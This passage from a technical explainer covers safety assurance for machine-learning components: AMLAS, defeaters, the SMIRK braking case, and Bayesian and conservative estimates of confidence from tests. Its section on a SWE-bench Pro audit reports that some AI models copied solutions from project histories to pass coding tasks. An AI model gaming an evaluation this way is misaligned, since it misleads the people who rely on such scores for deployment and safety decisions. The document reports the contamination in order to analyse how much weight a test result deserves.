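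The deployment argument also depends on monitoring after release. Clinical use of an AMLAS-based system for diagnosing prostate cancer revealed a hazard the designers hadn't identified, in which the system correctly classified a sample as cancerous but marked too little of the tissue. The team had to go back to the hazard analysis. A supplier with no plan for such discoveries weakens the deployment sub-claim, even if the car leaves the factory with the right network installed.

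### Assurance claim points

The data and learning stages have a special place in the AMLAS argument. Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues introduced assurance claim points in *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* (2011) to separate the argument that the system is safe from the argument that a particular part of that safety argument deserves trust. Safety cases tend to mix the two. An assurance claim point is a small black square drawn on an inference, an item of context or a piece of evidence, and it refers the reader to a separate confidence argument about that part.

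In AMLAS, the claim that the model satisfies its safety requirements has two such marks, one on the model, which leads to the learning argument, and one on the data, which leads to the data argument. Verification evidence demonstrates the claim, but Hawkins and colleagues require both arguments because, as with traditional software, the development process also needs assurance.

This is sensible because, even if the detector passes every verification test, we can't tell from the score whether labelers left some people unmarked or whether the team tuned the network until it passed. Those are facts about the data and the learning process, and more tests on the same images wouldn't uncover them.

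Reviewers can also use the marks as a checklist, because a square with no argument behind it is a gap. Parts of the diagram without a square may still need a confidence argument. Paterson and colleagues say that the descriptions of the system and its environment might deserve them too, but they left these out of the diagram to keep it readable.

### Searching for defeaters

Checking documents against a template finds the problems that the template's writers anticipated. To find others, a reviewer can look directly for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim. *Eliminative Argumentation* (Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, 2015) presents a method built around this search, in which confidence in a claim grows as people identify and eliminate defeaters. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein sort defeaters by what each one attacks.

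| Target | Name | Example for the detector |
|---|---|---|
| The claim | Rebutting | The detector missed 40 of 2,000 pedestrians in a track trial. |
| The inference | Undercutting | All four sub-claims held at delivery, but a later software update could raise the miss rate. |
| The evidence | Undermining | Some verification images may have leaked into the training set. |

The reviewer goes through the argument piece by piece. For each claim, she asks what would make it false. For each inference, she looks for a way the premises could all be true and the conclusion false, which amounts to attacking the side-claim. For each piece of evidence, she asks how it could look the way it does and still mislead. She then challenges the answers in the same way. For example, if the supplier responds to the suspected leak by searching for duplicate images, she can object that the search would miss two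 different photographs of the same pedestrian. Any doubt that nobody can eliminate stays in the case as residual doubt, for someone to accept or reject openly.

Sorting the doubts helps because each of the three kinds needs a different response. More testing can settle a doubt about the claim, but not one about future software updates. If the doubt is about leaked images, rerunning the same test repeats the problem.

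Reviewers can't be sure they have found every defeater, but they can estimate how many they have missed. When Borg and colleagues inspected SMIRK's requirements, they used capture-recapture, a technique biologists use to count animals. Suppose one reviewer finds 10 problems and another, working separately, finds 8, with 4 in common. The second reviewer found 4 of the first one's 10, which suggests she finds about 40% of all problems. Her 8 would then be about 40% of the total, so there are about 20 problems. The two reviewers have found 14, which leaves about 6. The estimate will be too low if both reviewers have the same blind spots, so it helps to choose people with different backgrounds.

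Recording these doubts well is a separate problem. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) argue in *Defeater Cards* that teams record defeaters inconsistently and often lose the reasoning behind them. In one of their examples, the claim is that a drone can fly safely in current wind conditions, and the defeater is that it may meet unexpected turbulence higher up. A later reviewer would want to know who raised that doubt, which drone it applied to, and how it was resolved.

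They collected 46 papers, some of them from neighboring fields such as AI auditing, and two of the researchers coded the material independently. From this, and from the team's own experience, they derived 16 documentation criteria and arranged them on a card under six questions. A card for the detector's suspected leak might read:

- **What:** Verification images may have entered the training set. The assessor suspected this because no access records exist.
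- **When:** During review of the release candidate.
- **Who:** The assessor, whose background is in automotive testing.
- **Why:** A leak would inflate the verification score and could hide a miss rate of about 1 in 20.
- **Where:** The verification sub-claim, in all operating conditions.
- **How:** Search for duplicates, then test on newly collected images. Reopen the question if the supplier retrains the network.

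Gohar and colleagues have so far applied the cards to only two safety-critical systems, from different domains, and they describe the result as showing initial feasibility. They leave user studies and broader testing to future work. The cards could plausibly help when staff change or a product gets a new version, but nobody has yet shown that reviewers who use them find more defeaters or resolve them better. The researchers also acknowledge that the criteria partly reflect their own judgment.

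### SMIRK, a published case

SMIRK, the emergency-braking demonstrator, is good to practice on because its developers published the code and data along with the safety case. When SMIRK's radar predicts a collision within 4 seconds, a neural network decides whether the camera image shows a person. A second learned component, part of what Borg and colleagues call the safety cage, then rejects images that look too unlike the training data, to keep the car from braking for objects that aren't people.

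Its deliberately minimal operating conditions are a single-lane rural road with clear markings, clear daytime weather with the sun overhead, and a speed of up to 70 km/h. There is no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at constant speed. People sitting or lying on the road are outside its scope.

All the images come from a commercial driving simulator, which also supplies the labels. The team scripted 4,928 scenarios with pedestrians and 100 with simple shapes such as cones and pyramids. Of the simulator's eight human figures, three appear in the development data, two in the internal test data and the other three (a woman in business clothes, a child and a male road worker) only in the verification data. One company led the training and another the verification.

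The network must meet six performance requirements. It located pedestrians to within 12.8 cm on the verification data, against a limit of 50 cm, and it processed images fast enough in system tests. On the verification data, the results for the other four requirements were as follows.

| Measure | Limit | Network alone | With safety cage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
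| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses within 80 m | 1% as written, 3% as tested | 0.13% | 2.3% |

Borg and colleagues conclude that the complete component meets all its requirements. In the simulated braking tests, SMIRK began braking at the first possible moment in all 25 of the main pedestrian scenarios and avoided a collision in 23. It never braked for any of the simple shapes.

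### What the developers admit

The developers acknowledge that nothing appears in a simulated scene unless somebody scripts it, so the network processed very few objects other than pedestrians. All the human figures have the same radar signature, and the developers say that more realistic signatures might have changed the system test results. They haven't systematically analyzed how the case would carry over to a real car. They also cite their earlier finding that very similar tests can give considerably different results in different simulators.

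Their error log lists people partly outside the image and children seen from far away. It also lists the safety cage's unreliability at close range, which is why they switched off its anomaly check for objects less than 10 meters away.

The industrial partners were reluctant to put their names to anything that might suggest liability, so the project largely removed the traceability of each partner's contributions. The developers acknowledge that this threatens the validity of their work. It also removes some of the process evidence about who did what, which reviewers could have used to assess development rigor, although the project was otherwise unusually open.

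### What a reviewer could add

In the fourth row of the table, the test limit does not match the written requirement. Under the requirement, no pedestrian may be missed in more than 20% of the frames in 99% of five-image sequences, so at most 1% of sequences may contain a pedestrian missed in two or more frames. The test allowed 3%, so the observed 2.3% passed the test but fails the requirement. The network alone would have met both limits. The 3% limit may be a deliberate change or a mistake, but it needs an explanation or a correction in the safety case.

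Within 50 meters, the safety cage raises the number of images with a missed pedestrian from 165 to 2,927. Of the 2,762 additional misses, 2,546 involve the male road worker, 203 the child and 13 the woman. The cage learned what is normal from three figures in casual and business clothes, so it may well treat work clothes as an anomaly. The component still meets the 7% limit, and the error log doesn't list the road worker as a problem. But particular trouble with road workers is a gap in a system for country roads, and an average conceals it.

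These misses could be worse than they look because once the cage rejects an object, it keeps rejecting it, whatever later images show. One wrong rejection could therefore prevent braking for the rest of the encounter, and a percentage of images doesn't show how many encounters that would affect.

Two findings support using the cage. The hazard analysis found that a driver can still brake for a pedestrian whom SMIRK misses, but has no chance to counteract unnecessary braking. The cage also reduced false positives within 80 meters from 330 to 23. Still, a reviewer could ask the developers to justify accepting 2,762 more misses to avoid 307 false positives.

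The 93% in the first row comes from the example requirement in AMLAS. The developers say they validated it in a feasibility analysis and in system tests. The analysis can show that the target is achievable, and the tests can show that the simulated car brakes when the target is met, but neither derives the number from an acceptable level of risk.

The calculation is also odd because it divides correct detections by all images within 80 meters, including those with no pedestrian. Adding the hits and misses gives 152,186 images with a pedestrian out of 158,066, so a perfect detector would score only 96.3%. SMIRK with its cage detected the pedestrian in 98.0% of the images that contain one. The same denominator makes the miss rate in the second row look slightly better, at 3.2% instead of 3.4%. Neither correction changes a verdict.

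The verification set has 208,884 images, but they show only three human figures, each walking or running through hundreds of scripted scenes. The set therefore provides strong evidence about those three figures but much weaker evidence about pedestrians in general. In addition, four of the 25 braking scenarios use a figure from the training data.

Finally, the braking tests check whether SMIRK starts to brake, not whether it prevents a collision. In one passing scenario, a pedestrian runs toward the car from 20 meters away, and the car slows only from 16 to 15.99 meters per second before hitting her. This is a limit of the whole system that no detector could have done much about, and the component's safety case would not have revealed it if the team had tested only the network.

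These problems don't mean that SMIRK was careless work. Reviewers can find them because the developers published their requirements, counts and breakdowns. A less open project might have had worse gaps that nobody outside could see. Some of the problems are also easy to resolve. The developers could justify the 3% limit in a paragraph, add road workers to the cage's training data, and test on new figures.

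### Since SMIRK

The developers proposed SMIRK as a test bed for extending a safety case to wider operating conditions and for trying the system in other simulators. Paterson and colleagues cite it as impartial evidence about the benefits and limits of AMLAS. They also describe how a team that included Hawkins applied AMLAS in full to a wildfire alert system. They say that AMLAS has supported guidance for defense, healthcare and the car industry.

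SMIRK's 34 documents follow the 2021 version of the method. A reviewer using the 2025 version would also ask for the log of deployment assumptions and evidence that the team had checked the real platform against it.

The published applications show that different teams can use AMLAS to produce a complete case, but not how many gaps such a case still contains. SMIRK can't help answer that because its developers insist that it never be used in a real vehicle. Paterson and colleagues are still evaluating the method and list several open problems, including how to define precise metrics for safety requirements and how to justify the four data headings from a safety perspective. Until researchers solve these, an assessor can use AMLAS to check whether a supplier has justified its numbers, but must judge for herself whether the justification is good enough.

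## Weighing test results from a weak process

After reviewing the supplier's documents, the assessor has a passing test report and a list of reasons to doubt it. It would be careless to ignore the doubts, but she can still learn something from a flawed test, so discarding the report would usually be a waste. She can use Bayes' rule to work out how much the result should change her confidence.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

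Suppose a detector counts as adequate if it misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 pedestrians in its intended conditions, and as inadequate otherwise. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 0.5 corresponds to odds of 1, and 0.95 to odds of 19. In terms of odds, Bayes' rule is a multiplication:

odds after the pass = odds before the pass × P(pass given adequate) / P(pass given inadequate)

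The fraction at the end is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. A ratio of 1 leaves the assessor's belief unchanged.

Suppose she sets aside everything else she knows about the detector and starts from a probability of 0.5, her prior. An adequate detector passes the test with probability 0.95 and an inadequate one with probability 0.05. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.05 = 19, so her odds go from 1 to 19 and her probability from 0.5 to 0.95, her posterior. (These figures are invented, like the earlier ones for the detector.)

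To apply the rule, she estimates how probable the test result is given the claim, rather than how probable the claim is given the result. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend this direction in their 2020 manifesto because people usually find it easier to estimate the chance of a concrete observation than that of a general claim. It also follows cause and effect, since the quality of the detector helps to produce the test result.

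### Why a high posterior is not enough

Now suppose a colleague trusts this supplier and gives the detector a 94.7% chance of being adequate before seeing any test. His test is nearly worthless because inadequate detectors pass it 90% of the time. A pass has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 / 0.90, or about 1.06, and raises his confidence only to 95%. Both people report 95% confidence after a passed test, but almost all of his comes from his prior trust in the supplier.

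Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, therefore separate confidence in a claim from confidence that the evidence justifies it. They assess the second using confirmation measures, which philosophers developed to express how strongly evidence supports a claim. The table gives four of these measures, where C is the claim, E is the evidence and logarithms are to base 10.

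| Measure | Formula | Assessor | Colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keynes | log [P(C given E) / P(C)] | 0.28 | 0.001 |
| Eells | P(C given E) − P(C) | 0.45 | 0.003 |
| Good | log [P(E given C) / P(E given not-C)] | 1.28 | 0.02 |
| Kemeny and Oppenheim | [P(E given C) − P(E given not-C)] / [P(E given C) + P(E given not-C)] | 0.90 | 0.03 |

Good's measure is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. The measures can rank evidence differently. Evidence that raises a claim's probability from 1% to 10% scores higher on Keynes's measure than evidence that raises one from 50% to 90%, but lower on Eells's. Bloomfield and Rushby aren't much concerned by this, because an assurance case needs strong evidence, and the measures are likely to give similar results for strong evidence.

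Evidence can also favor a claim strongly and still leave it improbable. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a medical test that never misses a disease but wrongly flags 10% of healthy people. If 1% of the population has the disease, a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 10, but the patient's chance of being ill is still only about 9%. An assessor therefore needs both the likelihood ratio and the posterior probability. In their 2025 report on quantifying confidence, Bloomfield and Rushby first check with a measure such as Good's that the evidence discriminates between the claim and its negation, and only then take the posterior as the confidence in the claim.

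A worked example in that report shows that the posterior can be a poor guide to the strength of the test evidence. The example models software testing with a test oracle that may be wrong. After the software passes, the probability that it is correct is 99.49%. But incorrect software would also pass 33.07% of the time, so the likelihood ratio is only about 3, and most of the confidence comes from a prior of about 98.5%. Bloomfield and Rushby say that they made up the inputs. The 33.07% figure is also impossible on the inputs they print, under which incorrect software passes at most 30% of the time. The printed inputs give about 14%, which raises the likelihood ratio to nearly 7 and the posterior to 99.8%. The error therefore more than halves the strength of the evidence but changes the posterior by only about 0.3 percentage points.

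### A test whose images may have leaked

The detector's supplier has no access records, so the assessor puts the chance that verification images leaked into the training set at 30%, whether the detector is adequate or not. If they did leak, she expects an inadequate detector to pass with probability 0.9, because it has in effect seen the answers. An adequate detector passes with probability 0.95 either way. The probability that an inadequate detector passes is now

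0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.305,

and the likelihood ratio falls from 19 to 0.95 / 0.305, or about 3.1. Starting again from 0.5, her posterior is about 0.76 instead of 0.95.

The pass should also make her trust the test less. Averaged over adequate and inadequate detectors, a pass has probability 0.925 if the images leaked and 0.5 if they didn't. This likelihood ratio of 1.85 raises the probability of a leak from 0.30 to about 0.44, so a supplier would be wrong to offer the good result as evidence against a leak.

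After the pass, her beliefs divide as follows.

| | No leak | Leak |
|---|---|---|
| Adequate | 53.0% | 22.7% |
| Inadequate | 2.8% | 21.5% |

Nearly all of her remaining doubt comes from the bottom right cell, an inadequate detector that passed because of a leak. A more demanding test on the same images would barely reduce that doubt. Even if no inadequate detector could pass without a leak, the likelihood ratio would rise only to 0.95 / 0.27, or 3.5. Her posterior would return to 0.95 if she established that there was no leak, and drop to 0.51 if she established that there was one, because a contaminated pass is almost no evidence that the detector is adequate.

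A failure would still have been informative, cutting her probability that the detector is adequate to about 0.07, compared with 0.05 for a test she knew to be clean. The two figures are close because a leak helps bad detectors pass but doesn't make them more likely to fail. She can therefore discount a pass heavily for contamination and still give a failure on the same images almost full weight.

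The supplier might offer a second test on another batch from the same store of images. If the whole store either leaked or didn't, and the two results are otherwise independent, the two passes together have a likelihood ratio of only 3.7. Bloomfield and Rushby explain why with a rearrangement of Bayes' rule. For a first piece of evidence E1 and a second E2,

P(C given E1 and E2) / P(C given E1) = P(E2 given C and E1) / P(E2 given E1).

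New evidence supports a claim most when it would be unlikely given the old evidence alone but likely if the claim were also true. After the first pass, the assessor already expects a second pass on images from the same store with probability 0.91, so it would raise her confidence only from 0.76 to 0.79. She expects a pass on newly filmed images with probability 0.73, so that result would raise her confidence more.

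### Precise measurements of the wrong thing

Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, explain more generally what is wrong with the leaked test. They adapt a four-level hierarchy of uncertainty. The lowest two levels cover randomness in the world and statistical confidence in a measurement, which they describe as the integrity of the evidence. The third concerns the validity of the evidence, meaning whether it is complete and relevant enough to support the intended judgment. At the fourth, people may not understand the situation well enough to know what evidence would be relevant.

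A leak of test data into development undermines the validity of the test result. Testing on ten times as many images from the same store would greatly narrow the supplier's confidence interval around the miss rate, but a leak would be just as likely. Burton and Herd count an argument as strong only if the uncertainty is mild at every level, so good statistics can't compensate for an unexamined assumption at a higher level.

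They apply this to a network that recognizes pedestrians. Because there is no complete definition of a pedestrian, the doubt is at the fourth level, where more test data of the usual kind helps little. One of their remedies is to change the requirement to detecting every obstacle, human or not. They also discuss components like SMIRK's safety cage, which reject unfamiliar inputs. Developers can test such a component, but unfamiliar inputs are rare and hard to define, so the conditions for measuring its effectiveness are difficult to justify.

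Accurate data can support the wrong conclusion. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a wartime case in which the US Army Air Force wanted to know where to add armor to its planes and had counted the bullet holes in those that returned. The fuselage had 1.73 holes per square foot and the engines only 1.11, which seemed to favor armoring the fuselage. The statistician Abraham Wald recommended armoring the areas with fewer holes, because planes hit in the engine had mostly not come back. The counts therefore showed where a plane could be hit and still fly. The detector's supplier could make the same mistake by saving video only when an earlier detector reports a pedestrian. The test set would then omit everyone that detector missed, and careful labeling would not reveal the omission.

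Some doubts about validity can go straight into the calculation of a failure rate. Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, do this for a component that recognizes stop signs. It may fail without warning on at most 0.002 of the signs. The test images come from German streets, but a car might cross into France, or Germany might redesign its signs. They estimate that 0.0005 of the uses will fall outside the tested conditions and assume the worst, that the component fails every time there. The test must then demonstrate a failure rate of

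(0.002 − 0.0005) / (1 − 0.0005) ≈ 0.0015.

A quarter of the permitted failures is set aside for conditions that nobody tested. This works because out-of-scope use affects a fraction of the inputs, so the resulting failures can be counted in the claimed rate. If a leak happened, it could undermine the whole measurement, so the assessor has to treat that possibility as doubt about the entire result. Tightening the target to 0.0015 would not protect her from it.

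Safety metrics for machine learning, such as scores for robustness to image noise, raise the same question of validity. Burton complained in 2022 that researchers had optimized individual properties of models and produced a fragmented set of metrics, and that it was unclear whether the methods could ever add up to an acceptable level of safety. In a later analysis, Burton and Herd point out that developers measure properties they hypothesize are related to safe behavior, and need a separate argument that the hypothesis is right. If adequate and inadequate detectors reach a given robustness score about equally often, the likelihood ratio is close to 1, and reaching that score is weak evidence of adequacy, however precisely it was measured.

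### The audit of SWE-bench Pro

In July 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Pro, a widely used benchmark in which an AI model has to change existing software so that it passes tests the model can't see. The developers of such benchmarks take the tasks from the histories of real projects. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the pass rate of frontier models on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

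An automated filter first flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents then investigated each one several times, and a researcher made the final judgment that 200 were broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Five experienced software engineers also reviewed each flagged task, forming their own opinion before they looked at the automated analysis. They judged 249 to be broken, or 34.1%. The two reviews agreed on the type of defect in 74% of cases, so the engineers' review is a partial check on the agents' work.

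Neither review rechecked the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so these may contain further defects. The filter relied partly on records of failed attempts, so it may be worse at detecting tasks that are too easy to pass. A forum post, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, reports another audit that covered the whole set and judged 15 to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. This provides some corroboration, although the figure includes only ambiguous tasks and overly narrow tests.

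The defects distort scores in both directions. Some tests require details that the instructions never mention, so they reject correct work. Others check too little and accept incomplete work. The engineers judged this the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents did so for 4.1%. The two types of error may cancel out in the average score, but each weakens what anyone can infer from a result.

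Suppose, loosely following the engineers' figures, that 20% of tasks are too strict and pass correct work only 20% of the time, while 10% are too lax and pass incomplete work 90% of the time. On the remaining 70%, correct work passes 95% of the time and incomplete work 5% of the time. The strict tasks alone would reduce the likelihood ratio of a pass from 19 to 16, while the lax tasks alone would reduce it to 7, though there are half as many. Anyone citing passes as evidence of good work should therefore worry more about lax tests than strict ones.

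If a developer argues that a model is safe because it lacks a dangerous skill, a failed task supports the argument. With the same invented numbers, a failed task is 19 times as likely after incomplete work as after correct work if all the tests are sound. Overly strict tests alone reduce that ratio to under 5, because they also fail models that complete the task correctly. OpenAI uses evaluation results in its deployment and safety decisions, and acknowledges that flawed evaluations can misrepresent safety cases.

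A model that scored 80.3% passed about 587 tasks. If 200 tasks are broken, only 531 are sound, so at least 56 of the passes were on broken tasks. By the engineers' count of broken tasks, at least 105 were. Lax tests would explain some of these passes, and lucky guesses or remembered solutions might explain others, just as the detector's good score made a leak more probable. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' stored histories.

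In February, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) judged SWE-bench Verified increasingly contaminated and recommended switching to SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI withdrew that recommendation in the July audit. Replacing a contaminated test removes a known defect, but the new test needs the same scrutiny before its results are given full weight.

### How much depends on the chosen numbers

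All the detector's probabilities are judgments, so someone who dislikes the result can dispute any of them. *Safe AI* (2022) argues that some published methods for quantifying confidence in assurance arguments give implausible results, and that relying on these techniques in safety engineering is unjustified without strong evidence that the numbers are trustworthy.

This is a good reason not to accept or reject a detector because a formula gave 0.76. Bloomfield and Rushby instead recommend applying the ideas mostly qualitatively and using numbers in "what if" experiments to sharpen those judgments. Barrett and colleagues likewise chose Assurance 2.0 for a frontier AI case partly because its comparative judgments would be useful even if it couldn't establish an absolute level of confidence.

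Here is such an experiment for the detector. It gives the posterior after a pass for different priors and different chances of a leak.

| Chance of a leak | Prior 0.3 | Prior 0.5 | Prior 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| 10% | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| 30% | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| 50% | 0.46 | 0.67 | 0.82 |

The posterior ranges from 0.46 to 0.98, so the objection is right about any single figure. But the car maker only needs to know whether confidence reaches 95%, and it doesn't in any entry with a leak chance of 10% or more. At a 30% leak chance, the assessor would need a prior of about 0.86 for the pass to give 95% confidence. A supplier who wants to rely on this test would have to defend that prior with other evidence, which is a much more specific dispute than whether probabilities are subjective.

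People who disagree about the prior can still agree on the likelihood ratio, which is 3.1 across the 30% row. Halving the chance that an inadequate detector passes without a leak, from 0.05 to 0.025, raises the middle entry of that row only from 0.76 to 0.77. Lowering the chance that it passes a leaked test from 0.9 to 0.5 would instead raise the entry from 0.76 to 0.84. The 0.9 is a guess, which the supplier could replace with a measurement by training some deliberately poor networks on the verification images and counting how many pass.

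The assessor can also catch mistakes by checking whether her subjective judgments contradict each other. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that Keynes's measure has a second form, log [P(E given C) / P(E)], which must give the same value as the first. Suppose she says that a pass would raise her probability from 0.5 to 0.95, a factor of 1.9. Asked separately, she says that adequate detectors pass 95% of the time and that about 80% of all detectors she sees pass tests like this one. Those figures give a factor of only 1.2, so at least one of her judgments must be wrong. If half of those detectors are inadequate, an 80% pass rate means that inadequate ones pass about 65% of the time, and she has greatly overestimated how much a pass should raise her probability.

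## What testing and development quality say about failure rates

The calculations with Bayes' rule treated the verification test as a single pass or fail and used invented probabilities for both outcomes. When a claim is about a failure rate, the assessor can derive these probabilities from the number of trials. She can also work out how many trials could be replaced by good evidence about development.

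### Trials without a miss

Suppose the detector misses each pedestrian with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that it detects all of n pedestrians is then (1 − p)ⁿ. At the claimed limit of 1 in 1,000, this falls to 5% when

n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995.

People quote about 3,000 failure-free trials for 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. The 95% describes the test, which a detector with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 or higher would pass at most 5% of the time. The assessor's confidence in the detector also depends on her prior. Her confidence would also be about 95% if she started out thinking every failure rate from 0 to 1 was equally likely, but hardly anyone believes that about a real detector.

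A trial here is an encounter with one pedestrian. If 3,000 frames show 150 people for 20 frames each, the supplier has at most 150 trials. The different kinds of encounters also have to occur in the same proportions as in real use.

Even a good detector can easily fail a test that allows no misses. One with a true miss rate of 1 in 2,000, half what the claim allows, has only a 22% chance of detecting all 3,000 pedestrians. The supplier can instead plan a longer test, with about 4,740 trials if it allows one miss or about 6,300 if it allows two. The earlier score of 8 misses in 10,000 is weak evidence that the true rate is below 1 in 1,000, because a detector exactly at that limit would do at least that well about a third of the time. With 8 misses, 95% confidence would take about 14,400 trials.

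### How doubt can dominate the claim

Suppose an expert is willing to say only that she has confidence 1 − x that the failure probability is at most p. Bloomfield and colleagues worked out the worst that this statement allows. All of her confidence could sit exactly at p, and all of her doubt could sit at certain failure. The probability of failure that she should expect on a random demand is then

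(1 − x)p + x.

With 95% confidence in a miss rate of 1 in 1,000, this is 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05, or about 0.051, and the 0.05 for doubt makes up 98% of the total. Her statement therefore guarantees only that the expected miss rate is at most about 1 in 20.

To guarantee an expected rate of 1 in 1,000, she could make a stricter claim and hold it with more confidence. If she claims 1 in 10,000, she needs about 99.91% confidence. To guarantee an expected rate of 1 in 100,000, she would need more than 99.999% confidence. Bloomfield and colleagues think real experts are unlikely to express that much confidence, and that others wouldn't believe them if they did.

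The bound is deliberately pessimistic, since few people who doubt a detector think it might miss everyone. If the expert could show that her estimate was wrong by at most a factor of 100, the worst possible miss rate would be 1 in 10 and the expected rate about 0.006. Bloomfield and colleagues mention this option but warn that such limits are harder to defend. They also model more realistic beliefs, in which doubt is spread smoothly over the possible failure probabilities. In one example, the most likely failure probability is 0.003, and the expert is about 67% confident that the true value is below 0.01. Her expected failure probability is about 0.01, which is more than three times the most likely value but far below the 0.34 that the worst-case formula gives for the same confidence.

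### Conservative Bayesian inference

Testing can remove much of this doubt, because a detector that misses everyone can't get through many trials. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues introduced the approach now called conservative Bayesian inference in *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*. The assessor states only the beliefs she can defend. Of all the priors consistent with those beliefs, she then uses the one that gives the least favorable answer after updating on the test results. For example, in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018), an assessor might be 80% confident that a robot will have no catastrophic failure in a certain unsafe state, or 90% confident that the probability of such a failure is below 0.001.

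Suppose the assessor has studied how the supplier developed the detector and is 90% confident that its miss rate is at most 1 in 10,000. She says nothing else about the rate. After n trials without a miss, how confident should she be that the rate is below the claimed 1 in 1,000?

To find the least favorable prior, she has to place her belief where it hurts the claim most:

- Her 90% goes exactly at 1 in 10,000. A lower rate would make a clean test more likely and so strengthen the case for a good detector.
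- Her 10% goes at 1 in 1,000, where the detector just fails to meet the claim. Among inadequate detectors, this one is the most likely to survive the test.
- Nothing goes in between, because a rate there would satisfy the claim.

Bayes' rule then gives her confidence after n clean trials:

0.9 × 0.9999ⁿ / (0.9 × 0.9999ⁿ + 0.1 × 0.999ⁿ).

For 1,000 trials, 0.9999ⁿ is 0.905 and 0.999ⁿ is 0.368, so the result is 0.957. Any other prior that fits her statement would give a result of at least 0.957. The table shows the same calculation for weaker evidence about development.

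| Prior confidence in 1 in 10,000 | Confidence in 1 in 1,000 after 1,000 clean trials | Clean trials needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.957 | 830 |
| 0.5 | 0.711 | 3,270 |
| 0.1 | 0.215 | 5,710 |

An assessor who starts with a prior of 0.5 needs about 3,440 clean trials to reach 0.957, while her better-informed colleague, who starts at 0.9, needs 1,000. In this example, the evidence that justifies the higher prior reduces the testing needed by about 2,440 encounters with pedestrians.

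The same 1,000 clean trials lower the worst-case expected miss rate from about 0.1 to about 0.00014, given a prior confidence of 0.9 that the miss rate is at most 1 in 10,000. Before the test, the worst-case formula assigns the remaining 0.1 probability to certain failure. The clean trials rule that out, and the remaining doubt then raises the expected miss rate most when it is placed at a miss rate near 0.0011. Salako and Muhammad (2025) give a general solution for problems of this kind in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*. They stress that conservatism depends on the question, since the worst prior for one question may not be the worst for another.

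This improvement applies only to doubts that the test could have exposed. If there is a 5% chance that the test was invalid, perhaps because images leaked, the clean trials provide no assurance in that case, and the pessimistic formula still applies to that 5%. In their argument templates for autonomous systems, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) separate the two kinds of doubt by attaching the statistical confidence to the claim and recording doubts about the assumptions as defeaters. They consider combining the two numerically to be very much a research topic.

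### Vague priors and a single miss

An assessor who tries to avoid these judgments by treating all failure rates as equally likely still assumes a lot. This uniform prior puts most of the probability on high failure rates, which a short test rules out. Salako and Muhammad show that, with this prior, software needs 4,602 demands without failure to justify a 99% probability of handling the next 46. They then kept only three facts about the prior: the small probabilities it gives to the two lowest ranges of failure rates and the large one it gives to the rest. With the least favorable prior that fits those facts, the same claim needed between about 39,000 and 47,000 demands, depending on where they drew the line between the ranges.

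The calculation for the detector also assumed that it had no misses in testing. A single miss reduces the conservative confidence to zero, however many successes accompany it. This happens because the assessor's statement allows her to place the whole 90% on a miss rate of exactly zero, and a detector that never misses can't have produced the miss. To prevent this, she also needs evidence for a lower limit on the rate. If she is certain that no detector of this type misses fewer than 1 in 100,000, one miss in 1,000 trials gives a conservative confidence of 0.19, compared with 0.957 for no misses. Reaching 95% takes about 5,400 trials with one miss, compared with 830 with none.

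### Trials that resemble each other

All these figures assume independent trials. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) drops this assumption by adding a second unknown, the probability that a failure follows a failure. If that probability is higher than the ordinary failure probability, failures cluster. For example, a car that enters fog may make several mistakes in a row.

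Suppose the assessor is still 90% confident that the failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000, but gives a 5% probability to clustering of this kind. In the worst case, that 5% belongs to an inadequate detector whose test cases are so alike that if it passes one, it passes them all. In a simplified version of Salako and Zhao's calculation, her conservative confidence in a failure rate of at most 1 in 1,000 peaks at about 93%, short of 95%, after some 2,200 clean trials. It then falls to 87% after 10,000 clean trials and 47% after 30,000.

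A detector with a miss rate of 1 in 10,000 should miss about three of 30,000 pedestrians, so a perfect record begins to suggest that the test cases were too easy or that the scoring overlooked some misses. More trials without a miss can therefore lower confidence in the detector. Salako and Zhao find that a few failures can then support more confidence than none, because they show that the test can produce a failure. The supplier needs evidence that the encounters differ from one another and that the scoring catches misses, since more of the same trials won't fix the problem.

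### What carries over to machine learning

Some conventional software is simple enough that it may have no faults. In Salako and Zhao's example, an assessor is 70% confident that a reactor protection system is fault-free. Tests without failures can't be evidence against this, so even if she suspects that the tests are correlated, her confidence in a bound on the system's failure probability levels off instead of falling. If she thinks there is a 10% chance that the tests are correlated, her confidence approaches 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.1), or 0.875.

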